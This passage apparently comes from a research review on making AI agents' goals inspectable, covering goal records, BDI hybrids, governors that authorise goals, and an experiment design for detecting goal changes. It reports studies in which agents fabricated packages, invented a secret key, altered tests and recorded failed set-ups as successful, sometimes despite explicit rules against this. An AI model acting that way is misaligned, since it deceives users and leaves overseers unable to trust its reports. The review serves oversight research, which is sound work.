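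The timing of such a check could matter. Another probe predicted the agent's next moves from activations recorded before or after the model wrote out its reasoning. It predicted the next move correctly 54 per cent of the time from the later activations and 40 per cent from the earlier ones. But it predicted all of the next four moves correctly more often from the earlier activations, 13 per cent of the time compared with 9 per cent. Random guessing would get all four right 0.4 per cent of the time. An observer looking for signs of a new long-term aim might therefore learn more from activations recorded before the model starts to reason.

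### Surprises that agents see and ignore

An agent can revise a goal in response to a surprise only if the surprise affects its reasoning. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether surprises have this effect in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by planting complete solutions where agents would come across them. In two sets of programming tasks, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the working folder. In AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing email, the help text listed a command that would return the solution. The researchers counted how often agents saw the solution and how often they then opened, ran or requested it.

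| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used or inspected the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | 6% or less |

The ranges cover the models gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A trained for command-line tasks. An agent might avoid a planted solution because it suspects a trap or considers copying dishonest. Engländer and colleagues used another language model to check the agents' written reasoning for such motives, and found that the agents typically had not mentioned the solution. When the researchers put the solution in the prompt, the agents used it and solved many more tasks.

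More reasoning made agents more likely to interact with the solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b did so in 11 per cent of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37 per cent at its highest. Removing a file-editing tool, which forced the agent to use the command line, roughly doubled the rate on software repairs. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with the editor rely on habits learned in training and examine their surroundings less.

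Using a planted solution changes an agent's plan but not its task, so these results do not measure goal changes. They are evidence, however, that reading a result and writing the next thought is not enough for discrepancy detection. An agent that overlooks a file called "solution" could also overlook the mine at location-e, even with the sonar contact in its input. But none of the models was among the strongest available, and the gains from extra reasoning suggest that stronger models would overlook less.

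### Impossible tasks and unreported obstacles

An impossible task gives an agent a good reason to revise its goal, because no change of plan will help. The agent should drop or weaken the goal and tell the user. In an example from *Just Do It!?* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to find a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago, long before YouTube existed. It sorted the videos by date and kept scrolling. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removed capabilities that a task required and found that agents often carried on anyway.

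Newer models can recognise an impossible goal in at least some settings. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) describes a game in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change events. Whatever the agent has read stays true, so reading the wrong record can make the change it needs impossible. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 often made this mistake. Afterwards, they almost always gave up the change or attempted it while stating that it would fail.

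Giving up an impossible change is a warranted revision, even if the agent itself made the change impossible. The attempts that could not succeed are harder to classify. The actions alone suggest that the goal was unchanged, but the text alone suggests that the agent had lost hope of achieving it, so classifying these attempts requires both records.

In the most serious cases, the agent conceals the obstacle. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, asked agents to set up software projects that each required a package they could not legitimately obtain, such as one on a private server for which the agent had no password. The tests could pass only if the agent faked the package or altered the tests. Matter ran two published systems, Repo2Run and SetupX, with several models.

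The agents usually tried to install the package, failed, and wrote a stand-in that made the tests pass. Both systems then mostly recorded the set-up as successful. In a larger project, SetupX needed a secret key that was not available. It searched for the key, tried to guess it, then invented one and changed the test to match.

If the date-parser agent wrote its own fake time-zone file and reported 40 passing tests, the result would look like success to the user, and no check of the test results would reveal the problem. The only sign of it would be the log entry where the agent found that the file was missing. A program could compare the log with the final report and flag every failed installation or missing file that the report omits. These flags would not prove that the goal had changed, but they would show a person which parts of the log to read.

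If the goal was to pass tests, these agents kept it and found an illegitimate way to achieve it, but if the goal was a working installation, they replaced it with something easier. An explicit rule makes the second reading more plausible. Matter added an instruction to SetupX's prompt that prohibited stand-ins and defined the correct outcome as reporting that the environment could not be configured. With Qwen3.5 Plus, SetupX faked the package in all 16 runs without the rule and in 15 of 24 runs with it. In those 15 runs, the agents had a written definition of success for this situation and did not follow it.

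Giving the agent a legitimate way to stop made a large difference. Matter built a simpler agent with both the rule and a clear way to stop and report a problem, and neither Qwen3.5 Plus nor GPT-5.6 Luna faked a package in any of 16 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate of faking could still be up to about 17 per cent. The same remedy worked in Repo2Run and SetupX only after Matter added a dedicated tool for reporting the problem. Repo2Run also needed a new prompt that put less emphasis on passing the tests.

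## Keeping an explicit record of goals and their changes

An agent's goals are inspectable to the extent that an observer can tell what the current goal is, when it changed, what evidence the change was based on, who or what allowed it, and whether the agent's behaviour changed accordingly.

Answers about an agent's goals usually come from its transcript, the full text of its thoughts, actions and results. Many coding agents also keep a to-do list, which the model writes and edits as it works. A goal record is a structured entry stored for each goal, with its source, reason, status and the conditions for dropping it.

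| Question | Transcript | To-do list | Goal record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the goal now? | The observer infers it from the request and later remarks | Current items, often a mixture of goals and steps | The entries marked active |
| When did it change? | Only if the agent happened to mention it | Only if the software keeps old versions | A dated entry |
| On what evidence? | Usually in the text, but not linked to the change | Usually missing | A link to the log |
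| Who or what allowed it? | Clear only if a user asked for it | The model edits its own list | A named rule or person |
| Did behaviour follow? | The actions are there, but the goal to compare them with may not be | Ticked items are the model's own claims | The observer compares the entry with the actions |

A goal record contains no actions, so answering the last question also requires a transcript. The record and the transcript are most useful together. Suppose the coding agent that settled for 39 tests had a goal entry requiring all 40 original tests to pass. If it deleted one test and stopped, the entry would still be active, and a short program could compare the record with the transcript and detect the mismatch.

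### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Researchers built agents with explicit goals long before language models. The best-known design is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) traces it to a philosophical account of people as planning agents. Beliefs are the agent's view of the world, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are states the agent would like to bring about, and they may conflict. Intentions are the desires it has chosen to pursue, which must be consistent with one another.

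On each cycle, the agent merges new observations into its beliefs, generates options from its beliefs and current intentions, and filters out options it cannot achieve. The remaining options become intentions, and the agent selects a plan for each, usually from a library that people wrote in advance. Unlike goal-driven autonomy, this cycle has no separate step for explaining a surprise, but it adds commitment, since the agent keeps each intention until a stated condition is met.

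Suppose Remus has committed to clearing GA2. If its commitment is blind, it continues until it believes the area is clear. If it is single-minded, it also stops when it believes the task is impossible. If it is open-minded, it also stops when the reason for the goal disappears, for example because the operators have closed the lane. A separate setting controls how often it checks these conditions, from rarely in a bold agent to often in a cautious one. An observer who knows these settings can predict which events should change the goal, and so recognise a change that should not have happened.

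Agiollo and Omicini warn that designers of language-model agents increasingly treat explicit beliefs and goals as unnecessary because the model can act without them. They argue that this weakens the engineering of larger systems, though they do not test the claim in their survey.

### Where hybrids put the language model

Several systems combine a language model with a BDI agent. According to *astra-langchain4j* (2026), ChatBDI uses the model as an interface between people and BDI agents, and there has been little work on building language models into agent-programming toolkits. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) presents a chatbot for child-helpline training in which the model similarly handles the language, while rules control the scenario. The paper also describes a robot whose language model translates requests into commands for a BDI agent, then explains the robot's behaviour from that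 agent's stored state. The model could still misreport that state, but an observer could check the explanation against it.

NatBDI chooses plans by using a language-processing program to check whether each plan's conditions follow from the agent's beliefs. A developer writes the plans as rules in restricted English, and if no rule applies, a policy trained by reinforcement learning takes over. Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026) report in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* that thirteen hand-written plans substantially improved NatBDI's results on a set of simulated science tasks. However, each rule applied only to the task it named, such as fetching a metal pot.

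Lawton and colleagues, at the University of Utah, built an agent that writes its own plans and uses a language model in most phases of the cycle. They call it "self-aware" in the limited sense that each prompt tells the model how the rest of the system will use its answer. One of their test questions asks how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon at his record pace. The agent handles it in seven phases:

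1. **Perceive.** The model extracts specific facts, general facts about the type of problem (such as "task requires computing a ratio") and a desire.
2. **Formalise.** The model turns the desire into a stored intention with a type, a goal in words, a satisfaction condition and a list of the values it needs.
3. **Deliberate.** The model looks for a matching plan in a library, or writes a new one as a graph of steps.
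4. **Execute.** The agent runs the steps, in parallel where possible, using web search, a command line and a file reader.
5. **Verify.** A program tests each step's result and disregards the step's own report of success.
6. **Satisfy.** The program tests the satisfaction condition. If it is false, the agent returns to phase 3 with the facts it has gathered.
7. **Review.** After every three intentions, the model keeps, edits or deletes plans in the light of their success rates.

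About 90 per cent of the conditions on individual steps have the form "this belief is known", which the program checks by matching text. For the rest, the model writes a small logic program or, failing that, judges the condition itself. Matching text takes almost no compute and gives the same answer every time, but it only confirms that a value exists. In one run, the agent searched for the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace, and its final answer was about 0.0004 instead of 17. A wrong speed stored under the right name would pass this check. The satisfaction condition for the whole intention has the same weakness, because any final answer meets it.

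Lawton and colleagues tested the agent on 53 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, using the small model Qwen3-8B.

| Run | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Up to three attempts per question, with feedback on wrong answers | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |
| One attempt, with the 52 plans from that run | 5 of 53 (9.4%) |
| One attempt, with no stored plans | 5 of 53 (9.4%) |

People score about 95 per cent on these questions, and early GPT-4 agents scored about 30. Lawton and colleagues attribute their agent's errors to poor web searches and to searching the web when it should have opened a supplied file. With stored plans, the agent reached 16.95 on the Kipchoge question, but this was marked wrong because the agent had not rounded it. They did not run Qwen3-8B without the BDI loop, so we can't tell from the scores whether the explicit structure helped.

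This agent also never revises its goal. It writes the intention once, before the main loop, and after every failure it looks for another plan. Consistency checks before commitment, a lasting record of where each belief came from, and human approval are future work. An observer can read the current goal, but the design does not yet need a way to explain or authorise changes because the goal never changes.

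### Goal models that direct a language model

*Toward a Requirements-Driven Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Developing Trustworthy AI Agent Systems* (Banihashemi, Lespérance and Liaskos, July 2026) proposes giving the language model much less control. People first draw a goal model, a diagram that divides a goal into subgoals and tasks and assigns them to people, programs or language models. Translation rules then turn the diagram into a program in IndiGolog, a logic-based language for controlling agents. Each goal becomes a procedure for pursuing it and a logical variable that records whether it has been satisfied.

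Their example is scheduling a meeting. The organiser, a symbolic program, must first collect everyone's constraints, either by email or with an online poll. If it chooses email, it delegates the messages to a communication agent. A language model reads each reply and returns three lists of times: available, preferred and possible if necessary. The program stores these as facts, and a constraint solver picks the time. Before deployment, the IndiGolog interpreter can search possible runs for one that breaks a rule, such as choosing a time before every important participant has supplied constraints.

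If the language model misreads "any day except Tuesday" as "Tuesday", it will still output three well-formed lists, and the program will store Tuesday as available. Banihashemi and colleagues present a design without an experiment and leave the accuracy of such interpretations as an open question. The goals are easy to inspect largely because the agent can't invent any. For example, it can switch from email to a poll, but it can't decide that the meeting is unnecessary.

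An explicit record of goals doesn't by itself limit the language model's control. *Graph of Goal-Oriented Thoughts* (Badagliacca, Caruso and colleagues) describes a conversational agent whose goals are things it needs to learn from the user. The agent stores these goals in a tree, each marked satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. A language model reads the user's message and judges whether each goal is complete. An observer can see the status of every goal, but if the model misunderstands the user, the record will be wrong.

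### A record for the mine at location-e

Fan and Lan suggest that a persistent intention record should contain the goal, its rationale, the plan, the conditions for continuing and reconsidering, the authority behind it and its termination status. The example entry for Remus below adds links to evidence and a history.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | G4 |
| Goal in words | Ships can pass location-e without meeting a mine |
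| Success condition | (not (mine-at location-e)), confirmed by a second sonar pass |
| Source | Language model, 14:35 |
| Evidence | Sonar contact at 14:00; cable seen at 14:30 |
| Explanation | E1: drifted mine 78%, float 18%, submarine 4% |
| Authority | Rule 2: the vehicle may clear mines inside the lane |
| Priority and budget | Ahead of GA2; at most one hour |
| Plan | Approach, identify, clear, scan again |
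| Status | Active |
| Reconsider if | The identification of the object changes, or the battery falls to 7.5 hours |
| Drop if | No mine is present, or an operator cancels the goal |
| History | Every earlier value, with the time, evidence and authority for the change |

The agent must be able to add to the history but not overwrite it, or it could erase the change that an observer needs to find. The wording of the goal is for people, while the program acts on the success condition, status and budget.

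The next table shows how the record changes as Remus responds to the object. G2 is the original goal of clearing GA2. Remus has 2.5 hours more battery than it needs to clear GA2 and return home.

| Time | Event | Change to the record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Sonar detects an object at location-e | None; G2 stays active |
| 14:35 | The model proposes clearing location-e (G4), reporting a possible submarine (G5), searching for loose mines (G6) and catching the submarine (G7) | G4 active; G5 pending; G6 deferred, too little battery; G7 rejected, no plan; G2 suspended |
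| 15:05 | The camera shows a fishing float with a trailing rope | G4 closed, no mine present; G5 and G6 dropped, explanation E1 withdrawn; G2 active again |

G4 and G5 together need 1.5 of the spare hours. That leaves one hour, and the search in G6 takes two, so the program defers G6 but keeps its entry in case another goal ends early. The program also keeps an entry for G7, so that an operator can find out why Remus didn't pursue the submarine.

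Once the camera has identified the fishing float, G4's success condition is true, because there is no mine at location-e. A program that checked only this condition would mark the goal as achieved, and an operator might conclude that Remus had cleared a mine. The record therefore needs a separate entry for why the goal was closed. The link to explanation E1 lets the program find every goal that depended on the supposed mine. Without it, Remus might still surface to report a submarine that it had inferred from the float.

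### Separating proposals from authority

In this example, the language model proposes goals, a program with stated rules decides which to adopt, and only then does the stored state change. ChatHTN has a similar separation for plans. Fan and Lan describe it with a few equations. The agent's state at time t is

x_t = ⟨i_t, w_t, m_t, s_t, u_t, b_t, q_t⟩

where i_t is the active intention, w_t the information in the current working context, m_t the memory, s_t the stored skills, u_t the uncertainty, b_t the remaining budget and q_t any failure the agent is dealing with. The language model reads part of this state and returns a proposal:

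p_t = LLM(w_t, i_t, q_t)

A separate program, the governor G, reads the whole state and the proposal and selects an authorised action:

a_t = G(x_t, p_t)

The transition function T then updates the state, using that action and the next observation, o_{t+1}:

x_{t+1} = T(x_t, a_t, o_{t+1})

At 14:35, i_t is the intention to clear GA2, w_t includes the sonar data, and p_t contains the four proposed goals. The model's inputs in this formula do not include the battery level b_t, so the model may well propose more goals than Remus has the charge to pursue. The governor has b_t and can defer G6. If the model edits a to-do list directly, its proposal changes the state immediately, and nothing corresponds to G.

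Fan and Lan observe that current software often leaves G implicit in application code or hands the decision to another model call. With a second model, an observer can still find out which component approved a goal, but not which rule it applied. They also allow the governor to learn from results:

θ_{t+1} = L(θ_t, x_t, a_t, o_{t+1})

Here θ stands for the settings that control later decisions. Changing θ could make the governor better at choosing goals, but it also adds another kind of change to inspect. If Remus's rules loosen after several successful detours, the history needs to include the old and new rules and the goals each allowed.

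In the design chapter *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025), models propose and the architecture decides. The chapter divides the governor's work into three parts. An adoption filter decides when a candidate goal becomes an intention, for example after a feasibility check or human approval. An execution monitor tracks whether the conditions behind the intention still hold. A reconsideration policy sets which signals reopen the decision and how often the agent may replan.

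The chapter's example is an agent that looks after the batteries of a vehicle fleet. After an overheating alert, the agent's goal manager creates a diagnosis task. The language model suggests that fast charging in hot weather has unbalanced the cells, and proposes retrieving more temperature data and running a simulation. Other programs check the explanation against known faults and the proposed actions against policy. If the simulated risk is too high, a supervisor program may authorise a reversible reduction in power. If any check fails, the supervisor takes no action and alerts a person. Every decision goes into a log that engineers can replay.

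Remus's adoption filter would check feasibility, permission and battery reserve. The reconsideration policy would reopen G4 when camera images conflicted with the sonar data, but not each time the sonar's confidence changed by a percentage point. People still supply these rules, so the governor would have to reject goals they hadn't foreseen or refer them to an operator.

### The missing parts of a commitment lifecycle

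Fan and Lan use a scale from D0 to D4 to grade how deeply modern systems implement mechanisms from older architectures. D0 is a shared idea, D1 is a callable function, and D2 is explicit stored state. At D3, a trigger automatically changes what the system does, and at D4 the system also learns from the outcome. A goal record that the model can ignore is therefore at D2, while one that a governor enforces is at D3. They attribute much of the gap between these levels to a lack of authority, meaning that many systems store the right information but don't use it to control behavior.

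They place the BDI hybrids they reviewed, including the Utah agent, at D3. None has the full commitment lifecycle they describe, which covers continuing, reconsidering, delegating, suspending and abandoning a goal across different kinds of task. The closest systems each have a part of it:

- Cognitive Control Architecture compares an agent's actions with a graph of its intended ones and can intervene when they diverge, but it is designed for security.
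- Devil's Advocate makes an agent reflect and backtrack, but has no lasting goal entry that controls whether the agent continues.
- ADAS and AFlow change an agent's reasoning methods between trials. They cannot diagnose a failure and switch methods during a run.

A system's authority to switch methods during operation matters for inspection because a change of method can hide a change of goal. Suppose sonar works badly in muddy water and Remus switches to its camera. If it still has to confirm that the lane contains no mines, only the method has changed, but if it now stops after photographing the lane once, the goal has become weaker. Fan and Lan want the system to be able to change its method in response to a diagnosis without silently changing its goal, which requires separate entries and permissions for methods and goals.

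A single coder assigned the grades, which are provisional, and Fan and Lan leave a second coding for later. The grades could depend a lot on interpretation. The Utah agent, for example, earns D3 because a program verifies its steps and sends it back to replan, but a coder who thought that commitment required reconsideration might grade it lower. The review also covers only systems found by 26 July 2026, and Fan and Lan do not claim that it is exhaustive. It is good evidence that the complete mechanism was at least uncommon, but it does not show that adding the mechanism would improve an agent.

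### Whether explanations from goals help people

The case for a goal record depends on people understanding an agent better when they can see its goals. *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tested explanations that a program generates from a goal-plan tree, which divides a goal into subgoals, alternatives and actions. In one example, an agent's goal is to get coffee from a kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, so the agent fetches its own.

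When the agent is asked why it fetched its own card, it gives six reasons, including that it wanted kitchen coffee, that the colleague was not in the office and that it preferred the kitchen to the shop. If asked why it did this instead of borrowing a card, it gives only two: it had a card, and it preferred to use it. The second answer is a contrastive explanation, which leaves out whatever the two options have in common. In 1,000 randomly generated trees, contrastive explanations stayed roughly constant in length while full explanations grew beyond ten reasons.

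Winikoff then showed people three scenarios involving a pancake-making robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. Participants received full explanations, contrastive explanations or no explanation. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses after removing careless and inconsistent ones.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Contrastive against full: trust | Higher with contrastive explanations for both machines (median 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone, out of 5) |
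| Contrastive against full: preference | Contrastive preferred in two scenarios, full in two, no significant difference in two |
| Either kind against none: trust | No significant difference |
| Full against none: belief that the machine acted correctly | Lower with full explanations in two scenarios, no significant difference in the others |

Explanations showed no clear benefit over no explanation, which is discouraging, and Winikoff suggests that long or complicated ones may reduce trust. But the machines in the study were behaving properly, so it measured whether explanations make people confident in a sound agent. An operator reading a goal record needs to recognise when an agent has adopted a bad goal. Losing confidence would then be the right response, but the study did not test whether explanations lead to it.

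da Silva Ferreira Junior, Zukerman and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Impact and Critique Explanations of Predictions made by a Goal Recognizer*, come closer by including wrong answers. A goal recogniser made predictions that were correct, partially correct or incorrect. Some explanations gave only the main observations behind a prediction, while others added evidence against it. People rated the second kind better in most respects, but still kept to the recogniser's predictions when the explanation exposed their flaws.

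If people treat a goal record in the same way, an operator who sees a goal marked "active" could believe that Remus is still clearing mines even when its movements suggest otherwise. People might trust a record kept by the agent's own software even more than a prediction from outside. Any mismatch between the stored goal and the agent's actions therefore needs to be obvious, and the software should probably raise an alarm rather than rely on the operator to notice.

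### Objections to explicit records

A record may not match the goals the model is pursuing. Models have written explanations that contradicted their own scores, and a model could equally write "clear GA2" in a goal entry while its next actions served some other end. The governor can reduce this problem by requiring each important action to belong to a plan for an active goal. An action with no such plan then fails, whatever the model intended. This requirement does not reveal the model's motives, and an agent can still pursue a second aim with actions that also fit the first. If the route to GA2 passes a wreck, for example, Remus could slow down to photograph it without leaving its plan. The record is best read as a statement of what the agent is authorised to pursue, which an observer can compare with its behaviour.

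Fan and Lan raise a different difficulty, which is that the meaning of a natural-language entry depends on how a later model call interprets it. One call might take "make the lane safe" to mean removing every mine, and the next might take it to mean marking the mines on a chart. The goal would have changed even though the text had not. A formal success condition prevents this for the fields the program uses, but it may capture only part of what people meant. For example, the Utah agent's condition, that a final answer is known, is stable but far too weak. A reasonable safeguard is to store a few test cases with each goal and check new interpretations against them. One test case could specify that the goal is not achieved if a mine is marked on the chart but still in the lane.

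The record also has to stay outside the model. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, contrast language models with older knowledge-based systems, which changed a stored entry when given a fact. A fact in a prompt affects the current session but does not revise what the model learned in training. Telling a model once that G4 is closed is therefore not enough. The software has to supply the current record at every call, and the governor has to read its own copy.

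Fixed goals can prevent useful adaptation. Some of the models in the goal-drift experiments kept pursuing an old goal after their instructions had changed. An enforced record could make this worse if nobody had listed the event that should reopen the goal. The remedy is to let the model propose changes at any time, but not approve them, and to suspend goals instead of deleting them where possible. If changes are too easy, however, an agent might keep switching between GA2 and location-e without finishing either. Fan and Lan list both stale commitments and oscillation as ways their proposed mechanism could fail.

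Keeping the record up to date also takes time. With no stored plans, the Utah agent needs at least eight model calls for the Kipchoge question: one to perceive, one to formalise, one to write the plan and one for each of its five steps. The structure also creates new kinds of error. When a step stored its result under an unexpected name, later steps sometimes waited for a value that never appeared. Fan and Lan accept that a brief tool call may not justify a lasting intention. For a coding agent that fixes one spelling mistake, the user's request and the edited file are probably enough of a record. A vehicle that spends weeks out of contact has far more to gain from keeping one. Updating a few fields takes it little time compared with spending an hour clearing the wrong object.

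### An experiment with planted goal changes

A direct test would give observers the logs of agents whose goals had changed and measure how well they detected it. The model, tasks, tools and budget would stay the same, and only the record would vary. Fan and Lan recommend removing the stored state in one version and, in another, keeping the log but removing its control over the agent. Adding a summary to check whether a shorter text is all that observers need gives four versions:

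- the transcript only
- the transcript and a free-text summary about as long as the goal record
- the transcript and a goal record that the model fills in but no program enforces
- the transcript and an enforced goal record

Comparing the first and last versions measures the whole benefit. The two versions in between show how much of it comes from brevity, structure or enforcement.

The date-parser task could supply the runs. In some, the experimenters would plant a remark in the agent's history that passing the other 39 tests is enough, then use replays to confirm that the agent now treats passing 39 as success. Other runs would contain a change the user had approved, a new plan for the same goal, or no change at all. Without these runs, an observer who reported a goal change in every log would get a perfect score.

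Enforcement complicates the design because a governor may block the planted change, leaving observers with nothing to detect. The experimenters should count blocked changes as prevented, separately from detected ones. To measure detection, they would need some changes that get past the governor, for example through a tool it doesn't monitor. They should also include runs in which the record is wrong, since people who stick to a flawed prediction may also stick to a flawed record.

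Observers would answer the five questions about each log within a fixed time. For detection, a suitable score is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of real goal changes that observers report, F is the share of other logs in which they wrongly report one, and z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Suppose observers with transcripts detect 80 per cent of the changes and raise false alarms on 20 per cent of the other logs. Their d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. If observers with a record detect 95 per cent but raise false alarms on 60 per cent, their d′ is 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39. They catch more changes but are worse at telling them apart from ordinary events.

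The study would need about 150 independent judgements per version to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 60 to 75 per cent. It would need more if each person judged several logs, because judgements by the same person tend to be similar. The experimenters should also decide in advance how close two versions must be to count as equal. If the free-text summary matched the enforced record on detection and took no more effort to produce, the only reason to prefer the record would be the changes it prevented.
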